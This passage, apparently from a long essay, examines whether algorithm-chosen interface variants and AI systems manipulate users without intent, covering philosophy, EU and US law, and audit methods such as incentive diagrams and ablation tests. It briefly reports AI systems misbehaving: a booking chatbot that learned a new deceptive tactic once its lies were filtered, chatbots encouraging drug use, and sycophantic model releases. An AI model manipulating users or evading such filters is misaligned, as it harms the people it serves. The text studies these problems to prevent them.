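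This gives him a better answer about the delivery date. The shop may have chosen the date in a manipulative way, but the customers who relied on it weren't manipulated, because nobody did them an injustice. Credit Karma plausibly did manipulate the people it misled into applying for a card. However, Klenk also suggests that indifference to another person's reasons can itself be an injustice, which is how he explains what Iago did. If it always is, the shop did its customers an injustice too, and the two cases no longer differ. The answer works only if some indifference isn't an injustice, and we still need a way to tell when it is.

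The 2023 paper allows that people's weaknesses affect how bad manipulation is, even if they don't matter to its definition. If people were perfectly rational and noticed every reason by themselves, it would make no difference whether anyone tried to reveal reasons to them. Real customers can overlook a checkbox or feel guilty about missed Spanish lessons, so an operator's indifference can leave them worse off.

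In 2024, Klenk wrote that the ideal to which manipulators are indifferent needs a more detailed specification, and he described the comparison with what someone would have chosen in order to reveal reasons as an "initial idea". He also named the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative as a key challenge. The risk is real, because his 2021 paper had suggested that most machines can't grasp causes, let alone reasons, and may therefore be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them. Language models that can explain the case for and against a purchase have weakened that suggestion, but a model trained only on clicks still writes what it does because such text gets clicks.

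### Should we change what the word means?

Pepp and colleagues "tentatively favor" changing the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of machines. They don't claim that people already use the word in this sense. They favor the change because a useful concept would pick out systematic sources of bad influence, and intention is only one such source.

Daniel's encounter with the stranger in the shop was bad luck, and nobody can do much to prevent it from happening to someone else. By contrast, a test that keeps whatever brings people back will probably produce another guilt trip if somebody removes this one. Similarly, after Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking chatbot's lies, training gave it a new tactic. Such a system, like a manipulative friend, is likely to do it again, so a warning about either is useful.

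In their Cardiff University post, Pepp and colleagues add that the revised concept helps assign responsibility. They identify the algorithm itself as the manipulator, which shifts attention away from what particular engineers intended. On their view, the companies then have a duty to take precautions before releasing the algorithm.

Critics of the revised definition can answer that companies already have a duty not to release harmful products carelessly, and that food manufacturers are held to this duty without redefining "poison". Calling the algorithm the manipulator may even help a company shift blame to its software. Under the revised definition, calling an influence manipulative would also no longer necessarily mean accusing anyone of disrespect.

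The concept of manipulation may not need revising. Cohen, who denies that manipulation has a strict definition, lists features that make an influence more or less like the clearest cases. They include an intention to operate someone like a mechanism, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects and a departure from what people expect in the situation. The guilt reminder lacks the intention but has several of the other features, so Cohen could call it a fairly clear case or a marginal one without changing the concept. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

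The explanatory condition is also hard to apply from outside a company. An outsider can discover that a countdown timer is fake, but only the company's records would show whether it is there because it fooled people in a test. If calling the timer manipulative required this evidence, a company could resist the accusation by keeping its records private. Regulators and users would then do better to complain that the timer is false.

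Pepp and colleagues have a good case that we need a concept like theirs. The word "harmful" doesn't distinguish an accident from an influence that survives because it exploits people's mistakes, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to stop the influence. The case for calling the concept "manipulation" is weaker. A critic of the guilt reminder can say that the app kept it because it makes people feel guilty for no good reason, and most listeners will understand the complaint without that word.

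### Four winning variants

To compare the accounts, suppose an operator tested each of the four variants below against a plainer version, and software deployed each variant solely because it did better on the target metric. None of them won by luck, and nobody asked why they won. If manipulation strictly requires intent, then nobody manipulated anyone in any of the four cases.

The pre-ticked box adds travel insurance to a flight unless the customer unticks it. It may fit Barnhill's definition, which concerns direct influence on a person's attitudes, even though the box changes the form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it is hard to separate changing someone's situation from tampering with their mind. Iago, for example, deceives Othello indirectly by dropping a handkerchief where it will make him suspicious, but this still affects Othello's mind. The box works in a similar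 way if customers pay for the insurance because they haven't noticed it.

| Variant | Influence-centred account | Explanatory condition | Indifference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing reminder | Yes, if learners feel guilt that a missed lesson doesn't warrant | Yes, if it won because of that guilt | Yes, because the software kept it for its return rate, whatever reasons it gave |
| Pre-ticked insurance box | Probably, for customers who buy by mistake, though the box acts on them only through the form | Yes, if it won because people overlooked it; no, if they saw it and wanted insurance | Yes, because the software kept it for its sales, whether or not anyone saw a reason to buy |
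| False "pre-approved" label | Yes, because it gives people a false belief | Yes, if it beat more cautious wordings by making people too certain | Yes, because the software kept it for its clicks, whether or not it informed anyone |
| Clearer delivery date | No, because it gives people accurate and relevant information | No, because it won by informing people | Yes, because the software kept it for its sales and it informed people only as a side effect |

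## Does the law ask about intent or about effect?

Most laws that could apply to these four variants don't require anybody to have intended the manipulation, partly because a regulator can examine an interface far more easily than it can find out what the designers were thinking. Intent and knowledge mainly affect the size of the penalty and which people at the company are liable. An operator whose software picked a manipulative variant is more likely to escape liability because the law doesn't cover its kind of business, or because the harm is too small, than because nobody intended the manipulation.

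### Manipulation "in effect"

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25(1) forbids them to design, organise or operate an interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. These verbs describe the interface's effect on users, and Recital 67, in the preamble, describes dark patterns as practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. So if a social network's software selected a misleading button, the network couldn't defend itself by proving that nobody intended it to mislead.

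However, Article 25 covers only platforms, so it doesn't apply to the florist's own shop. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, including most tricks that get people to spend money. Shoppers therefore rely mainly on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which borrow from that directive, explain that nobody has to prove that a practice changed what customers did. The practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can break the rules if its presentation distorts that decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive adds that a dark pattern can be unlawful even if nobody intended to deploy one.

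### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would prohibit interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a florist or a language app.

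The proposal also has a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives three examples of banned practices: false claims that a product is running out, pre-ticked boxes, and shaming consumers for choices that don't benefit the business. For a blacklisted design, neither the company's intent nor the effect on customers would matter. A blacklist suits variants that software has chosen, because an inspector can recognise a pre-ticked box without knowing anything about the test that led to it.

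A blacklist works less well against an optimizer that keeps looking for new tactics, because the software could get around the banned designs much as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot got around its filter. The Commission could add new designs to the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list of unfair practices, not only the digital ones.

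They also point out that the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind that consumer law protects. This matters for tests of return visits. A learner who opens the language app out of guilt spends no money, but the guilt reminder would still have influenced a decision that the law covers.

For designs that encourage excessive use, the proposal relies largely on an off switch. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists the features that adults could turn off:

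- automatic play, or other uninterrupted consumption without regular breaks
- notifications unconnected to the user's own activity
- rewards for using the service at set times or more often
- features that simulate personal relationships

Minors wouldn't get these features at all, though separate rules for children would apply to some companies. The last item seems to describe companion apps, including those that told departing users not to go. It applies whether a company planned this behavior or a model learned it from its training data.

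Some members of the European Parliament think an off switch is too little. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak calls the decision to offer only an opt-out a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want the features off until a user asks for them. An operator could use A/B tests to find the place in the settings where the fewest people notice the switch. Article 29 of the draft would partly address this by banning interface design that undermines compliance with the new rules.

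None of this was law in December 2026. The Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a text, and the draft gives companies 12 months to comply after it enters into force.

### "Purposefully manipulative" techniques

The EU's AI Act is the hardest of these laws to interpret. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

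The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, even though "or the effect" suggests that intent is unnecessary. A company could argue that the technique must be manipulative on purpose and that only the resulting distortion can be accidental. The law would then not cover a message that won a test without anyone knowing why it worked.

The European Commission rejected this reading in guidelines published two days after the prohibition took effect. It treats "purposefully" as a description of the technique, which must be designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. It expressly includes systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulation from examples in its training data, or because manipulative replies earn better human ratings. It might also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance.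 The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read "purposefully" differently.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't define "incidental". The explanatory condition that Pepp and colleagues proposed would give the word a sensible meaning, since manipulation isn't incidental if it is the reason the system uses the message. A guilt reminder that won the A/B test because of the guilt would then fall outside the exception, while one that won by luck might fall within it, but only if the company had taken those precautions.

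While the EU AI Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) suggested in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that "purposefully" could be interpreted by inferring a system's intent from its behaviour, without assuming that it reasons as people do. On one account they cite, a system aims for an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it. A bandit algorithm that sends the guilt reminder arguably meets all four conditions for return visits, but not for guilt, because nothing in its records would let it recognise that anyone felt guilty. The approach works better for a language model that can represent what its users feel.

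An ordinary A/B test may not be covered, because software that only compares two averages probably isn't an AI system as the Act defines one. A contextual bandit or a language model is much more likely to qualify. The Act excludes research and testing before release, but under the guidelines this exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. It therefore wouldn't cover the language app's Monday message, which was sent during the trial.

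### How much harm is enough?

For most of the variants discussed so far, the harm requirement matters more than intent. Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the guidelines call on authorities to read the prohibition narrowly. They list the severity and duration of the harm, and the number and vulnerability of the people affected, as relevant. But the effect on each individual must always be "material and significant". A reminder that makes people feel slightly guilty doesn't meet that requirement, even if it affects ten million of them.

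The threshold leaves out most of what Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. It is better suited to cases like the chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in 2% of its simulated users. Under the guidelines, authorities consider the average member of the affected group, which could miss such a small minority, but they can look at specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

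Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could worsen somebody's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The guidelines do recognise that psychological harm can accumulate, and give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. But a regulator would still have to show a plausible link between the system's techniques and the harm, which is difficult when a person has exchanged thousands of messages with it and something else, such as losing a job, could also have caused the harm.

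### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Intent isn't part of the test, so a false "pre-approved" label is deceptive whether a copywriter planned it or software selected it from a thousand options.

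A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This test doesn't require intent either, but it treats small harms very differently than the AI Act does. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so a pre-ticked box that costs a million customers $8 each could qualify. Emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the same statement, which probably protects the guilt reminder.

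The table shows how three of these laws apply to the four variants from the previous section, assuming that an AI system selected each variant and nobody intended its effect.

| Variant | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | AI Act | FTC Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing reminder | Possibly, since the ban covers some kinds of shaming | No, unless it seriously harms someone | Unlikely, since the harm is mostly emotional |
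| Pre-ticked insurance box | Yes, as a banned design | No, because each customer loses too little | Possibly, if customers can't reasonably avoid it |
| False "pre-approved" label | Yes, because it misleads people | Only if the refusals cause significant harm | Yes, as deception |
| Clearer delivery date | No | No | No |

An accurate and helpful message breaks none of these laws, however the shop chose it, so the delivery date doesn't pose the problem for them that it does for Klenk's indifference view.

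California addresses intent most directly. Its privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of" impairing people's autonomy or choice, and agreement obtained through one doesn't count as consent. Under the state's regulations, a business's intent is a factor to consider but is "not determinative." If a business didn't intend the effect but knows about it and doesn't fix it, the interface may still be a dark pattern. "Deliberate ignorance" of the effect, such as never asking why its messages work, may also count against a business. These rules cover only choices about personal data.

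### Regulating the experiment itself

The laws discussed so far apply to the variant that users see. The DETOUR Act, a bill first introduced in 2019 by Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer, would also regulate the test. It would bar very large online services from designing interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices in order to get their consent or data. It would also require those services to get each user's informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. Congress has not passed the bill.

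This second rule would apply before anyone knew which variant had won, so neither the operator's intentions nor the result would matter. A user could refuse to take part in the search for whatever works best on people like her. But the operator could still show everyone the guilt reminder at once, because that isn't an experiment. Users would then receive the same message, and nobody would have compared its effects with those of a gentler one. Read broadly, the rule would also restrict tests of whether a clearer page prevents mistakes.

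Requiring consent would also make the results less reliable. People who agree to take part in experiments may react differently from those who refuse, and people who know that a company is testing appeals to guilt may resist them. These drawbacks make it important which tests the word "behavioural" would cover, but they don't show that secret tests are acceptable.

### Test records as evidence

Although deception doesn't require knowledge, a company's knowledge can make a case much more expensive. Under the federal law on online subscriptions, for example, the FTC can seek civil penalties if a company had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied" that it was breaking the law. Executives' personal liability often depends on what they knew. A/B tests are valuable evidence of knowledge because they record what a company compared, when, and with what results.

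In the Credit Karma case, the FTC alleged that the company knew from its A/B tests that "pre-approved" gave people false certainty. Click rates alone couldn't have shown this, since a phrase can also get more clicks because it is clearer. The inference depends on what else the company knew, such as how many applicants the card companies refused and why its own staff thought the phrase had worked. A company that has only click rates can much more plausibly claim it didn't know its wording was misleading.

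The settlement order also requires Credit Karma to keep records of its market and behavioural research, including A/B tests, surveys, focus groups, eye-tracking studies and recordings of people using the site. The FTC said this would help prevent further deceptive dark patterns. When the FTC announced the order, each violation could bring a penalty of up to $46,517.

The order doesn't require Credit Karma to do any of this research, and a company may have reason to avoid it. A company will test its sign-up page for sales whatever the law says, because the results are worth money. It could also ask 500 new customers whether they understood that they were subscribing. If 150 say no, the company must either change the page and lose sales, or keep the page and hold a document proving it knew customers were confused. The survey is useful to a company that would fix the problem, but one that wouldn't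 is safer not running it. At Amazon, some of the most damaging evidence came from employees who had tried to make the page clearer.

This reasoning shows what a cautious lawyer might recommend, not how often companies follow such advice. The risk is smaller where liability depends only on effects, because a company is then liable for a misleading page even if it never asked whether the page misled people. Ignorance helps mainly with penalties and personal liability, and California's rule on deliberate ignorance reduces that benefit.

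The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also make it riskier for a business to withhold evidence. According to the Legal 500 article, Article 34 would let a court or regulator require a business to produce evidence of how a practice works and affects consumers. Trade secrets would stay protected, but failing to produce the evidence could count against the business. The outcome is less clear for a company that never gathered any. If a court excused a large platform's lack of research as readily as a small florist's, the platform would still have some reason not to study how its practices affect consumers.

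### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks that stem from the design or functioning of their services, including their algorithms. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A platform can break these rules even if it never intended anyone to use its service compulsively.

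The Commission has relied on these duties in three sets of preliminary findings on addictive or harmful design. The first, in February 2026, concerned TikTok's endless supply of videos, which the Commission thought could put people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July the Commission made similar findings about infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram.

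The third, in November, is the closest to the philosophers' algorithm. It concerned TikTok's "For You" feed, which shows people more of whatever they watch, even if that is videos about sadness or weight loss. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that the Commission thought TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk or done enough about it. Users could press "not interested", but the algorithm gave more weight to how long they watched than to what they said they wanted.

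The Commission suggested relying more on users' explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, and regularly testing the algorithm. This would change what the system optimizes for, which goes well beyond removing a bad variant. The hypothetical Instagram algorithm went wrong by relying on viewing time.

These findings are based on foreseeable effects and the company's precautions. If TikTok had assessed the risk properly and taken effective measures, it might have met its duties even if some people still watched too many upsetting videos. The findings also don't depend on whether the feed manipulates anybody, because even an honest video about loneliness can do harm when it is the fortieth in a row.

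None of the three was a final decision when the Commission announced it. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate". Each case could end in a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor", míní EK* reports that another part of the TikTok investigation, on advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from the company. The design cases could conceivably end that way too.

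### The American trials

American courts have considered similar designs under much older law. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against risks it should have foreseen, even if it didn't want the harm or know about it. Negligence could therefore cover a harmful feature that an algorithm selected.

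The jury also awarded punitive damages, for which California law requires "malice, oppression, or fraud". Malice includes a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, so what the companies knew mattered at this stage. A company can therefore be liable for injuries because its design was careless, and owe punitive damages for the same design if it knew of the danger and disregarded it.

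That month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act in a case about child safety on its platforms. The act prohibits false or misleading statements that a business has "knowingly made". New Mexico's courts also apply that phrase to a business that would have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence. So a company may not have much of a defence if its software wrote a misleading sentence that no employee read, even though the act's wording seems to protect it.

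## How can manipulative variants be detected and kept out?

An operator that wants to take reasonable care needs to know whether a variant won by manipulating people, and it can't learn this from the test result alone. Carroll and colleagues (2023) divide the problem into four parts, which they call axes.

| Axis | Question | How to measure it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does influencing people raise the system's score? | Map what affects the score | The map needs clean boundaries, for example between a user's beliefs and preferences |
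| Intent | Does the system reliably act on that incentive? | Change its circumstances and see whether its behaviour adapts | Researchers don't agree on what intent means for software |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to influence them? | Ask them, or see how well they understand the system | People tend to say yes when asked whether a system influenced them |
| Harm | Are people worse off than they would have been? | Estimate how they would have fared without the system | Somebody has to decide what counts as worse |

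Incentive, intent, covertness and harm do not together define manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think it would be too broad to call a system manipulative whenever it has an incentive to influence people covertly and harmfully and does so, because that would include a bandit algorithm that tried a covertly harmful message once while exploring. Adding intent to the definition would exclude the algorithm, but then somebody has to measure intent.

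Covertness is also an imperfect sign of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that manipulation must be covert, because they think people who know about an influence and accept it have been persuaded. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness only as a useful proxy, because guilt trips can work without being hidden.

### Mapping an incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) maps incentives with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for the score the system tries to maximize, and nodes for other relevant factors, with arrows from causes to effects.

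In a causal diagram of a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks, one arrow runs from "posts" to "clicks", because people click on posts that suit them. Another runs from "posts" to "user's opinions", and a third from "user's opinions" to "clicks". The recommender's choice of posts can therefore affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

Because of that second route, the system may have an *instrumental control incentive* on opinions, meaning that it can raise its score by changing them. Formally, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, whichever optimal policy the system follows,

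E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the score and U_X(d) is what the score would be if X alone changed to the value that decision d would give it. Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can exist only if a path runs from the decision through X to the score. The path doesn't guarantee an incentive, and the diagram can't tell us how strong one is.

The method also applies to bandit algorithms, so we can diagram how the language app's reminders work. One path runs from the reminder through guilt to a return visit, and another runs through remembering the lesson. An auditor can use the diagram to spot the guilt path before any test has run, but only a person can judge that it is the worrying one, because the diagram represents both paths in the same way.

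Everitt and colleagues also suggest redesigning the recommender to maximize the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the predicted clicks. This wouldn't help with the guilt reminder, because people respond to guilt before the app has changed them, and an accurate model would predict that response.

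### Testing for intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that we can test without looking inside the system. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would make that action as good as the one it chose. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still have lit the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

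To apply this to the guilt reminder (B), suppose every learner will feel equally guilty whichever reminder they get. If B's whole advantage came from guilt, the plain reminder (A) would now do just as well, and software that repeated the test would have no basis for choosing B over A. In this sense, the process intended the guilt, whereas if B still won, the guilt was a side effect.

Many people will find that too generous to the software. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, says an agent can intend only results it foresees, which would rule out the guilt here. He also doubts that a bandit intends the results of its exploration, since it explores to find out what they are. A side effect may still matter if the agent knows it is almost certain. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021)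 offers definitions that don't require knowing what the agent is trying to maximize.

Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it answered the question about aspirin. By their definition, the model intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

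Another trial gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the extra sentence made the request sound more dangerous. Taken literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. It's hard to change one thing about a situation without changing another, which is also the main difficulty in testing messages.

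### Removing the guilt and testing again

An ablation test can measure how much of B's advantage came from guilt. The operator adds a third version, C, which mentions the learner's plan without the reproach. It should send all three to fresh groups, because B's original result may have been partly luck. Suppose the results are as follows, with 50,000 users in each group:

| Reminder | Users who returned |
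|---|---|
| A: "Your lesson on the past tense is ready." | 5,000 (10.0%) |
| C: "You planned to practise yesterday. Your lesson is still here." | 5,100 (10.2%) |
| B: "You said you'd practise yesterday. We waited." | 5,300 (10.6%) |

B beats A by 0.6 percentage points and C by 0.4, so the best estimate is that guilt produced two-thirds of B's advantage over A. The gap between B and C has a standard error of about 0.19 points, which gives z ≈ 2.1 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.78. Guilt might therefore account for almost none of B's advantage or for all of it. With 500,000 users in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 0.28 to 0.52. An ablation test usually needs more users than the test that picked the winner, because it measures parts of an already small effect.

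C also differs from B in ways unrelated to guilt. "We waited" suggests that somebody is there, which some learners may find friendly. Guilt may also work only in combination with something else. Suppose a fourth version, "We waited for you yesterday", brought back 10.1%. Guilt would then add 0.1 points without a mention of the plan and 0.4 points with one, so no single number would describe how much of B's success was due to guilt.

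### Asking the people who received it

Another test is to tell users how the message works and see whether it still wins. Half the learners would get a note explaining that the app chooses its wording by what brings people back, and that B seems to bring them back by making them feel guilty. The operator has to include the note with A as well, because any note might annoy people or remind them to practise. If B's lead is 0.6 points without the note and 0.1 points with it, B probably depended on people not noticing how it worked.

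The comparison is noisy enough that, with 50,000 users in each of the four groups, even that drop of 0.5 points would fall just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. A message that passes may still be manipulative, since people can recognise a guilt trip and give in to it anyway.

A comprehension test suits misleading messages. After people respond to a "pre-approved" message, the operator asks how likely they think approval is and compares their answers with the real approval rate. Franklin and colleagues propose that an informed decision has four parts: comprehension, accurate information, no manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. A short quiz can check comprehension, and perhaps whether people understand the AI's role. It should ask "What will you pay next month?" rather than "Did you understand that you would be charged?", because people tend to agree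 with whatever a survey suggests. The test doesn't help with the guilt reminder, because its readers may understand everything.

The operator can also ask people later whether they regret what they did. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. The first question matters because the platform may have influenced users by the time they answer the second. For example, someone who has come to like conspiracy theories may be very happy with the recommendations they get.

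Regret is also easy to miss in an average. Of the 5,300 learners who came back after B, about 5,000 would also have come back after A. Suppose 10% of those 5,000 regret coming back, but 60% of the other 300 do. The overall figure is then 12.8%, compared with 10% after A. If one in twenty learners answers the survey, chance could easily produce a difference that size. The angriest learners may also have deleted the app before the survey arrives.

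Outsiders have fewer options. They can survey users, or run what Carroll and colleagues call a sock puppet audit, in which simulated users interact with the real platform. But they usually can't assign real users to different messages, and research on a live platform typically violates its terms of use.

### Controls before, during and after the test

The easiest control is to keep manipulative variants out of the test. An operator can ban false timers, pre-ticked boxes and buttons that insult people who refuse, and require every factual claim to match a record of the facts. But these rules, like the filter on Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, catch only what somebody thought to look for.

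While the test runs, guardrail metrics can catch messages that annoy people. Douyin's notification system raised activity even with a penalty for opt-outs. But a guardrail metric may show no significant harm only because the test was too small to detect it. Suppose that 2.0% of users turn off notifications after A and 2.1% after B, so that B leads another 1,000 users per million to turn them off. With 50,000 users in each group, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 315,000 in each group.

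An operator can address this by reversing the burden of proof. It ships B only if the data rule out a worsening in the guardrail of more than, say, 0.1 points, rather than shipping B unless the guardrail has clearly worsened. Tests then take longer and cost more, which is presumably why a hurried team would prefer the other rule.

Before deployment, a person can read the winning variant and ask why it won. This is easy when the variant is a single reminder message and much harder when software writes to each user separately. If a chatbot treats 2% of its users badly, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no bad treatment. It makes more sense to sample from each group of users and from the highest-scoring messages, where any manipulation that testing has favoured will tend to appear. Reviewers also need the power to stop a launch. OpenAI released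 the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

After deploying a new version, an operator can leave a random group of users on the old one for a year and keep comparing the two groups. Meta ran such a comparison and found that sending fewer notifications increased use. It would not have learned this from a shorter comparison.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, which was meant to reduce late-night use. Instead, late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. According to Luo and colleagues, the campaign revealed that users had a strong appetite for the content it promoted, and the recommender learned from this and changed what it showed them in a way that ordinary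 use wouldn't have prompted.

This is a problem for anyone who adds a warning or a break reminder to a system that keeps learning, because users' responses become training data. It may also distort the long comparison. If both groups share one recommender, what it learns from one group can change what the other sees, and the difference between the groups will no longer reflect the full effect.

### Taking away the reward for changing people

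Another approach for learning systems is to change what they maximize. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a recommender would change its users before deployment. They train a model on records of past use, use it to simulate how people's tastes would develop under the new recommender, and compare the result with "safe shifts". One candidate for a safe shift is how tastes would develop if people saw random recommendations.

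For example, the man who liked woodworking would watch 12 minutes of woodworking videos or 13 minutes of conspiracy videos over two days. The penalty depends on how much less he would have watched those same videos with the tastes he would otherwise have had. If those are his original tastes, he would have watched 4 minutes of the second conspiracy video instead of 9, a difference of 5. If the system subtracts λ times this difference from the score, the conspiracy videos score 13 − 5λ and woodworking still scores 12, so woodworking scores higher whenever λ is above 0.2.

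In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse on the metric than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. But the penalty would apply equally to a new love of the piano and a new love of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders. In the 2023 paper, they add that the comparison involves a value judgement, since people left to themselves might become more polarized too.

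*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward for changing people instead of adding a penalty. The designer first marks some part of the world, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Training then counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. If the man's tastes are marked as delicate, the system scores the conspiracy videos as though his tastes had stayed the same, at 4 + 4 = 8 minutes, and chooses woodworking.

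Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long way round and earns 1. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender trained this way has no incentive to give users a taste for conspiracy theories, but it will still recommend them to users who already have that taste.

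It may also create such a taste by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which users always become more interested in whatever they see. Users' preferences still drifted, though more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat. So the method is safe only if actions that aren't aimed at the delicate part rarely damage it, which Farquhar and colleagues think would be hard to prove.

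A deeper problem with estimating these effects is that scoring an action requires knowing what would have happened if the man's tastes had stayed the same while everything else changed. Beyond a single step, no experiment can establish this without further assumptions, though a designer can calculate it in a simulation. A single reminder is easier to score. If guilt is the delicate part, B's score should be roughly what B would achieve without the guilt, which the ablation test estimated at 10.2%.

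Both methods have so far worked only on simulated users. Luo and colleagues experimented on real users, but they tested a campaign to reduce late-night use rather than a change to what the recommender maximized.

### Detectors, and learning to get past them

Software can also look for manipulative designs directly. Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues (*Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?*, 2024) trained language models to recognise dark patterns in text from shopping websites, half of it from the survey by Mathur and colleagues. The best model classified 96.9% of the texts correctly. It found 95.7% of the dark patterns, and 98.1% of the texts it flagged were dark patterns.

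Those figures come from a collection in which half of the texts were dark patterns. On a real website the share is much lower. Suppose it is one in a hundred and an auditor scans 10,000 texts. At the same error rates, the model would find about 96 of the 100 dark patterns and raise about 184 false alarms, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct. The model would still be useful if a person checked each warning, but not if it blocked texts automatically.

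The model also reacts to words such as "only", "few" and "limited". But "Only 3 left" may be true, and no classifier can determine that from the text alone. Screenshots seem to be harder to classify than text. Yada and colleagues cite a 2023 tool that used images of websites and apps and scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Their own model scored 0.969 on that scale, though on different data.

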